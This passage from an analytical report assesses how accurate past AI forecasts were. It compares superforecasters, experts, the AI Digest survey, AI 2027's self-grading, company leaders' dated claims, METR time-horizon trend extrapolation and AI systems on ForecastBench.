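| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest on both numbers, virologists did worst, and biosecurity experts were in between. The samples were small and none of the differences was significant at the 5% level, though the order was the same in more than three-quarters of the resampled datasets.

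Both virologists and superforecasters expected AI to help novices, but it made no measurable difference. The virologists' medians rise by ten points when novices get AI, and the superforecasters' rise by eight, which doubles the success rate they predicted. The table therefore doesn't show that superforecasters had a better idea of how useful AI was. The virologists did worse mainly because they overestimated beginners, as skilled people often do, and thought that nearly a third of novices would manage the work without AI.

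In the two studies, people underestimated AI on a written virology test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner with lab work. This resembles the pattern Prieto suspected on Metaculus, where forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and possibly slightly too much economic impact. So a correction for underestimating test scores can't safely be applied to forecasts of what people will achieve with AI.

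### Why did experts do better on the early AI questions?

The AI experts' advantage came partly from knowing about recent results. In the first round of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Minerva reached 50% at about the time those forecasts were due, and Steinhardt thinks that the superforecasters missed it while the AI experts may have known. One person who entered both the tournament and the Hypermind contest knew GPT-4's MMLU result months before the public did, and skipped that question for that reason.

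Organisers can remove much of this advantage by showing everyone the latest results. LEAP gives its panellists background values, which may be one reason its groups agree more closely. But news can't explain the whole gap in 2022, because the superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts after the first round and still finished behind.

A deeper understanding of AI may help too. Steinhardt could work out what existing methods would achieve in combination, which a generalist would struggle to do. But Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely statistically significant differences between the forecasts of LEAP's computer scientists, economists and policy specialists, which suggests that this kind of knowledge doesn't matter much across a whole panel. Expertise in the subject an AI is tested on isn't enough either, since the biologists did not foresee how well AI would do on a biology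 test.

Superforecasters may also have relied on the wrong base rates. Most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament on geopolitics, where it is often right to assume that things will stay roughly as they are. That assumption also worked on many of the tournament's 38 questions, which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. It works badly for a new benchmark. On LAMBADA, an earlier test of language models, the top score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly what later happened on MATH. A forecaster who started from the history of benchmarks rather than the current score would have allowed for a jump.

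This explanation would account for both the superforecasters' equal overall score and their poor AI forecasts. But LEAP's public sample provides some evidence against it. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group consistently expected more AI progress than the other. If good forecasters generally expected too little change, the accurate group should have expected less progress.

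Steinhardt thought the most likely reason experts did better in his second year was that they put in more effort. The researchers he had talked to in the first year were giving offhand opinions, while those he scored later had written down probabilities, with small rewards for accuracy. Hypermind's prizes were also small, averaging about $80 per participant for each benchmark over four years. But a more expensive forecast also underestimated progress. Steinhardt had paid around $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. It gave about a 75% chance that the top MATH score in 2026 would be below 50.3%, which Minerva reached in 2022. In LEAP, superforecasters write longer explanations than experts do, but this hasn't given them a clear lead on AI. Nearly half of their explanations exceed 100 words, compared with a quarter of the experts'.

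Selection bias is the most troubling possibility for anyone relying on experts. Optimists about AI may be more likely to become AI experts, as AI Impacts suggested, and people who expect AI to become powerful soon may be more likely to join a tournament about threats to humanity. AI experts in the tournament expected various AI milestones somewhat sooner than other participants did, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. If expecting fast progress is what led them into the field or the tournament, they would score well whenever progress was fast, whether or not they understood its causes.

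The climate forecasts fit this explanation better than the idea that experts know more. There too, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters, and they were less accurate. LEAP also fits. Its organisers sought out prominent people policymakers were likely to consult, including many who don't study AI's risks, and its experts' forecasts were similar to its superforecasters'. Neither comparison is decisive, because hydrogen and carbon capture may have had problems of their own, and LEAP began three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI progress widely known.

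Combining many forecasts matters more for accuracy than which group the forecasters belong to. The median of the tournament participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, an improvement more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. But pooling works by cancelling errors that run in different directions, and on the AI benchmarks experts and superforecasters erred in the same direction.

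## Short-range forecasts by AI specialists, scenario writers and company leaders

The people who predict the earliest dates for human-level AI mostly work at AI companies or spend much of their time forecasting AI. They also make many predictions that can be checked within a year or two. They have sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated progress on benchmarks. They have tended to underestimate revenue and to overestimate how much politics and public opinion would change.

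### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025 for AI Digest, a website about AI trends. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional with a short timeline. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040.

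Five of the questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench uses machine-learning research problems, and a score of 1 matches human experts. SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld uses simple computer tasks. Revenue means the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Public concern is the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, which raised some of the starting values.

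| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
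| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with one large miss on Cybench. Using the starting values after o3, the median forecast was much more accurate than a no-change forecast on four of the five benchmarks. It was only slightly more accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where it missed by 7 points and a no-change forecast would have missed by 9. On public concern, the median forecast missed by 1.4 points, while a no-change forecast would have missed by only about 0.2.

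The near-perfect FrontierMath median was partly luck. People who answered before o3 came out gave a median about 30% below the eventual score, and those who answered afterwards gave one about 10% above it, so the errors partly cancelled out. OpenAI had also measured the starting score of 24%, while the outcome depended on tests by Epoch AI, which had put o3 at only about 19%.

On Cybench, some respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. Others expected the tasks to be hard and didn't extend the existing trend. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents reasoned that companies were competing hard on the benchmark and that scores usually climb quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and isn't sure why scores stopped at 81%.

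Revenue was almost twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the starting value, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The three companies' revenue was closer to $6.4 billion by the end of that year. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew nearly fivefold. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predict. The revenue growth counts against his claim about usefulness, since even these respondents underestimated it.

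The intervals were about the right width. Roughly 77% of the 906 valid intervals contained the outcome, far better than the Metaculus community did on numeric AI questions in 2021. However, only about a third of respondents gave valid intervals, and they may have been more careful than the rest. All the intervals concern the same seven outcomes, so one surprising result, such as revenue, can make dozens of intervals miss at once.

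The respondents did worse on whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. Their median forecasts gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three related questions are weak evidence. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score the forecasts for it.

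### Ajeya Cotra's task horizon forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. On January 14, 2026, she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% task time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, and she added a few hours in case a faster recent trend continued.

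In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after its predecessor. Cotra decided her forecast was much too low. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, March 2026), she raised her end-of-year guess to more than 100 hours.

One of her two main reasons was that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. She also suspected that very long tasks are often bundles of shorter ones. A team can divide up a month-long project in a way that it can't usefully divide the debugging of one failing test. If so, an AI that reliably handles two-week tasks might be able to handle much longer ones by dividing them up, and the measured horizon could rise sharply.

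Cotra's January forecast now looks closer. METR's November update estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models, on a new and harder set of tasks. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 35 hours by the end of the year. That is above Cotra's January median but within her range, and far below 100 hours. The comparison isn't exact, because the tasks have changed and Cotra had doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure the best models by then.

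Cotra revised her forecast after one very uncertain measurement, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She acknowledged the uncertainty and said she didn't take the figure of 12 hours literally, but her new forecast still overshot, much as the FrontierMath forecasts did after o3. In both cases a striking new model was a good reason to expect faster progress, but forecasters raised their forecasts too much.

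In forecasts of AI capabilities, the kind of task can matter more than the date. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI's time horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the ratio at about 20 and said that well over 100 was plausible. A forecaster could therefore predict METR's measurements well and still be badly surprised by what AI can do on other software work.

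### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year, though their median forecasts were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. They should therefore have expected real progress to be slower than in the scenario, so a pace below 100% of the scenario's doesn't by itself count against their forecasts.

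The authors published their first grades in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. For each quantity they estimated a multiplier, which is 1 if progress matches the scenario's pace and 0.5 if it is half as fast. Roughly speaking, if a quantity reaches some level after six months in the scenario and nine in reality, the multiplier is 0.67.

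| Quantity | Scenario | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 44% |
| 80% task time horizon | Two different curves | – | 104% or 66% |
| AI's speed-up of AI software research | – | – | 17% |

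The overall figure depends on how the authors combined these multipliers. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The mean of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors instead grouped the predictions into categories and combined the category figures, getting 58–66%. They prefer this method because they are mainly uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. This is reasonable, and it makes their scenario look less accurate than the mean or median would.

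The task time horizon has two grades because the graph published in April 2025 contained a mistake. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown on that graph but 104% of the pace the model implied. Readers in 2025 saw the published graph, so a strict grader would use 66%. The 104% figure is more useful for judging the model.

The 17% is also easy to misread. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that he and his co-authors had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began. Suppose they believed the speed-up was 30% at the start and would reach 50% by the end of the year, but it actually rose from 10% to 32%. It would have grown by 22 percentage points, slightly more than the 20 they predicted, but a grader who starts from their original 30% would count only 2. AI Futures Project notes that, at the time, METR hadn't yet published a trial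 in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The error still matters because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they also changed what they counted. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress was very slow, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data and split the speed-up from AI into separate estimates for public and internal models. Removing SWE-bench should raise the overall estimate, while removing computing predictions that were mostly on pace could lower it. So the rise from 65% doesn't show how much AI progress picked up between the two gradings.

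Some of the improvement was real, though. According to Todd, the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Lifland said in the Second Thoughts comments that valuations had also roughly caught up. The largest error in August was about public salience. The authors had expected a survey measure of concern about AI to rise, but it didn't. They think AI has become much more prominent anyway and that they may have chosen a poor measure. A sceptic could fairly answer that people who work on AI notice attention to it more than others do.

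By November, the weakest part of the February grade had gone from behind the scenario to ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues inferred a speed-up from METR's estimate for Anthropic that the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. That estimate is too uncertain to establish a jump from 17% to over 100%, but it shows that the February figure was of little use for predicting the following nine months.

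The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. Some were easy. They admit that their description of how companies train chatbots to follow written rules was already true when they published it. They were right that AI agents for everyday errands would struggle to find users in 2025 while coding agents took off. They overestimated how far ahead the leading company would be. The scenario gives it a lead of three to nine months, and they put the actual lead at zero to two months. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that everything predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. Its author cautioned that these were the easiest predictions to check.

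After writing the scenario, its authors lengthened their timelines during 2025, then shortened them in early 2026, when coding agents improved faster than they had expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland looked back at an old model that had predicted superhuman coding in December 2028. He had distrusted the model and forecast 2030 instead, and he thought 2030 was looking more accurate. Three months later, he and his colleagues expected AI to surpass human researchers, a harder task than superhuman coding, in 2027. Neither the model's forecast nor Lifland's can be called right until superhuman coding is achieved.

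### Technical and political predictions

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, over a weekend in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checked its claims and found that the technical ones were mostly correct but the political and cultural ones mostly weren't.

Kokotajlo predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while working on a problem, then agents. He expected that by 2023 AI companies would earn enough to pay for training runs costing over $100 million, and his estimate of the size of the largest training run in 2024 was close. He also foresaw that chatbots would talk about their feelings and that companies would shape what the chatbots said.

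He expected a large surge in AI propaganda, and now says that forecast was basically wrong. He thought censorship and personalised feeds would sort people into bubbles and that the internet would split into separate ideological versions, such as one for a Christian coalition. Neither happened as he described. He also says he was probably wrong that AI would persuade people to change their political views.

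This is an impressive record for 2021, but people pay attention to the essay largely because it held up, and nobody has published a baseline for its claims.

Nardo argues that forecasters did well on technology by extending steady trends, but have no such trends to extend for politics. *AI 2027* also fits this pattern. In its scenario, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. If Nardo is right, a good record of forecasting benchmarks is weak evidence that someone can predict whether governments will slow AI down, which could move an AI timeline by years. The AI Futures Project now avoids part of this problem by forecasting how soon AI could reach each milestone if nobody deliberately slows it.

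The *State of AI Report*, written by investors, gives a larger sample. Each year since 2018 it has ended with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the investors grade a year later. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 of the 69 graded predictions as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, for a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

| Topic, 2018–2024 predictions | Graded | Score with half credit |
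|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 75% |
| Policy | 6 | 67% |
| Research | 16 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% |

These scores support Nardo on geopolitics but not on policy, where the predictions scored slightly better than those on research. With only four or six predictions in a topic, one different grade would move the score by up to 25 points, so the ranking means little. The authors say that most of their misses were mistakes of timing. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. Chips became central to the dispute only in 2022. The authors also underestimated some developments. For example, they expected investment in humanoid robots to fade, but it didn't.

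The authors attached no probabilities to their predictions, so the record can't show whether they were calibrated. Getting 33 of 69 right is almost exactly what one would expect if they were about 50% sure of each prediction on average, but it would mean they were badly overconfident if they were 80% sure. They say a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the events were unlikely. That may be true, but they offer no other baseline. The partial grades also leave a lot of room for judgment, especially for the 2025 predictions, which they graded as two hits, five partials and three misses.

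### Company leaders' dated claims

Todd thinks AI company leaders have been too optimistic, but only a little. He says someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months, up to three times as long, would have done pretty well.

The leaders look worse in two collections of graded claims. Jessica Taylor found in *2025 in AI predictions* that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades one of five settled claims as correct. But the Ledger is a selection of the loudest predictions, and Taylor warns that people who make striking short-range forecasts are more likely to expect striking progress, so neither list shows what share of all leaders' forecasts came true.

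| Who | Claim | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed, according to the Ledger |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI is probably smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| OpenAI | AI can make very small discoveries | 2026 | Exceeded |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI is smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 | Still open |
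| Anthropic | AI matches Nobel winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Still open |

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Taylor graded this false "in the relevant sense", because lines of code are a poor measure of who is doing the work. Amodei defended the prediction six months later. Todd's rule would extend his deadline by a year, to September 2026. The prediction would then probably be correct if he meant the code at Anthropic and companies like it, but probably not if he meant all the world's code.

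Altman's claim is harder to grade than the Ledger suggests, because he wrote only that the first agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. Luu would have excluded it for that reason. Coding agents were selling well that year. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025 and more than $2.5 billion a year by the following spring. So Altman was about right for programming and early for most other office work, which is roughly what Todd would expect.

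Musk's claim doesn't fit nearly as well. He made it in 2024, and in 2025 he said that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year and would come in 2026 "for sure". Todd's rule would postpone a verdict on the first claim until at least the end of 2027. Tripling the time allowed is strict for a six-month forecast but very forgiving for a longer one. Like the extra years Kurzweil asked for, it also helps only people whose predictions were too early.

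Mathematics is the main area where the leaders' forecasts were not too optimistic. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected AI to be able to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, called this "pure fantasy".

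Marcus did better with his prediction that no single AI system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025, which Taylor graded correct. The tasks came from a bet between Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Brundage expected that in 2025 AI would become capable of causing a very serious incident, and Taylor graded this prediction probably false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, which gave him a Brier score of 0.36, but AI solved one of the problems less than nine months after his deadline.

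These claims support Todd on coding and agents, where several forecasts came true a few months or a year late. They don't yet support applying his rule to human-level AI, because none of the leaders' claims about it has come true. Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 will be a better test than Musk's because the company has described what it means in some detail. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt restated that description in a form that is easier to check and gave it about a 6% chance. His Brier score will be 0.004 if Anthropic is wrong and 0.88 if it is right.

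## Trend lines and AI systems as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity were no more accurate than forecasts that simply assumed no change or extended the existing trend.

Pooling the forecasters' predictions raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the group's median, reached after four months of argument, was more accurate than a forecast of no change, but no such evidence that it was more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

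The choice of questions helped the two simple rules, since many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Suppose 30 questions are about events that each have a 5% chance of happening. About a fifth of the time, none of them happens. In that case, a person who correctly said 5% every time gets a Brier score of 0.0025, while a rule that always gives 0% gets a perfect score of 0.

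Only four of the 38 resolved questions were about AI capabilities. Assuming no change works badly for AI, and the trend line is a harder baseline to beat. In Steinhardt's first contest, a no-change forecast for the MATH benchmark would have missed by 43 points, and the forecasters missed by 38 points. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the median forecast was more accurate than a no-change forecast on all five benchmarks.

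### Extending METR's trend

To extend a trend, a forecaster needs a starting value and a growth rate, and has to assume that the rate will hold. For a quantity that doubles at regular intervals,

forecast = starting value × 2^(m/d),

where m is the number of months ahead and d is the doubling time in months. The 50% task time horizon was about one hour in March 2025. The table shows what the formula gives for November 2026, 20 months later.

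| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, the average pace from 2019 to 2025 | 2.9 | 7 hours |
| 5.5 months, halfway between the other two | 3.6 | 12 hours |
| 4 months, roughly the pace from 2024 onwards | 5 | 32 hours |

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, which implies a doubling time of 4.2 months. At the seven-month pace, the horizon would have reached 27 hours in December 2027, about 13 months later.

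Drawing a straight line was a good method if the scale was logarithmic, so that each doubling took up the same height, although choosing the slope was hard. A forecaster who instead added the average monthly gain in minutes from the previous six years would have predicted less than 80 minutes.

The comparison isn't exact, because METR changed its tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and timed people on two existing sets of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones to measure newer models.

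If METR's human times were wrong by the same factor in both years, the error would cancel out of the growth rate, but an error that affected only the new tasks would distort it. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If only the November figure were off by up to that much, the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. That range would include the 5.5-month forecast but not the seven-month one.

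*WeirdML Time Horizons* finds a growth rate similar to METR's but very different horizon lengths. It uses unusual machine-learning problems and has a language model estimate how long they would take people. Horizons on these problems doubled about every 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026. GPT-5's horizon was 14.5 hours, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tasks. A forecaster could estimate the growth rate from either source, but combining a horizon from one with a threshold from the other would produce a date that is off by a year or more.

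### The speed-up in 2024

By April 2026, there was good evidence that the slope had changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: METR's time horizon, an index built from many benchmarks, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and another based on WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well each curve predicted results over the next six months. Then they added one more observation and repeated the test.

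Progress sped up on every measure except WeirdML, compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Two lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which first appeared in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

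Testing curves on later data is much better than checking how well they fit past data. But the researchers chose their eight curves in 2026, when it was clear that reasoning models had mattered, and a forecaster in early 2024 had no reason to draw a second trend line.

Even a forecaster who noticed the faster pace in early 2025 had reasons not to trust it fully. The new trend was based on a handful of models, and a one-time jump can look like a faster trend. If the horizon keeps doubling every seven months but a new training method suddenly doubles it once more, it will appear to double every 4.4 months over the year that includes the jump, and then the old pace will return. The faster pace might also have depended on rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and that spending can't keep multiplying once it takes up much of the budget.

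Many forecasters therefore settled on a rate between the old one and the new one, as Ajeya Cotra did in January 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues had been using a median doubling time of 5.5 months, though they don't describe it as an average. In early 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his figure to four months and Lifland his to 4.5. They cited METR's revised estimates, which showed faster growth, and new models that had stayed on the faster trend. LEAP's median expert forecast was still close to the seven-month pace that spring.

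The forecast also depends on how one averages the two trends. For the 20 months from March 2025, averaging the doubling times gives 12 hours, averaging the growth rates gives 15, and averaging the two forecasts gives 20. All three are too low. A forecaster who was unsure which trend would hold would have done better to give a range covering both, from about 7 to 32 hours, than to report any of these averages as a confident single number.

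Some people erred the other way, by assuming that the growth rate would keep rising. One curve on the *AI 2027* graph showed an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. In August of that year, GPT-5 reached 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20. A commenter on the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) took this as strong evidence against the curve and could not see how a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon would appear that year. No such model appeared, and the record was still 1.5 hours in April 2026. In May it jumped to 3 hours 6 minutes, more than seven times GPT-5's horizon. The curve was too steep, but growth was still faster than a seven-month doubling time, which would have raised the horizon from GPT-5's 25 minutes to only about an hour by May.

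The slope may have changed again since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how fast the company is improving its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's central estimate as roughly twice (range 1.3 to 3 times) the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, which was already the fast period. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

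Lifland and colleagues responded by extending several recent trends to the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A straight line through AI's skill at choosing research directions gives July or September 2027. The share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and self-reported productivity gains give mid-2028. The dates fall within about a year of each other, but they rest on overlapping evidence from inside AI companies and on someone's judgment about what level on each graph corresponds to replacing the researchers.

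### Work outside the tests

The three measures on which Epoch AI found a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models directly on such problems. On WeirdML, which showed no speed-up, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused on that kind of work. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

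METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR to use, and its staff found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In another, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who extended the coding trend to all research would have missed these weak results.

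Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the same problem affects everyday work at AI companies. He compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with the 80% horizons expected on METR's tasks. The expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from his method, since he inferred the METR horizons from the models' general benchmark scores. More importantly, he found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the expected one between June and October. A widening gap means that the forecaster has the wrong slope for real work, whereas a constant gap would only delay the forecast.

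### Scores with a ceiling

Unlike a time horizon, a benchmark score can't pass 100%, so a rising straight-line trend in scores can't continue indefinitely. The top score on MATH was 50.3% in June 2022 and 69.6% a year later. Adding another 19.3 points each year gives 89% for June 2024 and 108% for June 2025.

The usual solution is to convert scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of questions answered correctly. The log-odds are 0 at 50% and rise without limit as p approaches 100%. The two MATH scores become 0.01 and 0.83. Extending the straight line through them gives 1.64 for June 2024 and 2.46 for June 2025, which convert back to 84% and 92%. On a graph of ordinary percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly near the top.

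Epoch AI used a refined version of this idea for its mathematics index. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Ability has no ceiling, so a forecaster can extend a straight line through it and still get sensible scores. Because the questions have different difficulties, the method can also put results from several benchmarks on one scale.

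A forecasting error that looks small in percentage points can look large in log-odds. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, only seven points too high. But the starting score was 71.7%, so the respondents expected the failure rate to fall from 28% to 12%, and it fell only to 19%. In log-odds, the score rose by 0.51, about half the 1.06 they had forecast.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark may be below 100%, because some questions have wrong answers in the answer key or can't be solved. Suppose the best score is 80% and a forecaster expects the log-odds to rise by 1. If the ceiling is 100%, the forecast is 92%. If a tenth of the questions are broken, the ceiling is 90% and the forecast is 86%. Epoch AI adjusted its WeirdML index for such ceilings and for points a model could earn by guessing.

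### AI systems on ForecastBench

An AI system can combine trend lines with news and some judgment, at little cost per question. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to test how well AI does this. It uses only questions about the future, so no model can have seen the answers in its training data. Half of the questions come from data series, such as share prices and interest rates, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

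In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The difference between Cassi and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), though a real gap could still exist.

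*What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a LEAP survey, published that February, on when AI would beat the superforecasters' benchmark. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Nobody can grade these forecasts yet, because matching the benchmark doesn't count as beating it, but all three dates look too late. Some of the superforecasters added that an early win would mean little, partly because so many systems enter that one would eventually succeed by chance.

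Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the comparison, but some of its objections are strong. Its paper *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024. Most of the superforecasters worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though research has found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment also thinks many of the market questions resemble data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

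The humans and the AI systems also answered different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's squared error from each forecaster's. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions, beating the market's 0.100 by 0.017. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that Cassi beat the market by 0.022 on its own set. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had received an unusually favourable mix of questions, and correcting for this made almost no difference.

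Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may copy the market. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. The superforecasters saw market prices too, so the comparison isn't unfair to them on this point, but copying the market makes the AI systems' scores look more impressive than they are. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did clearly better after a correction for the number of entries. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the market when tested alone.

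ForecastBench also ran its own plain models with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

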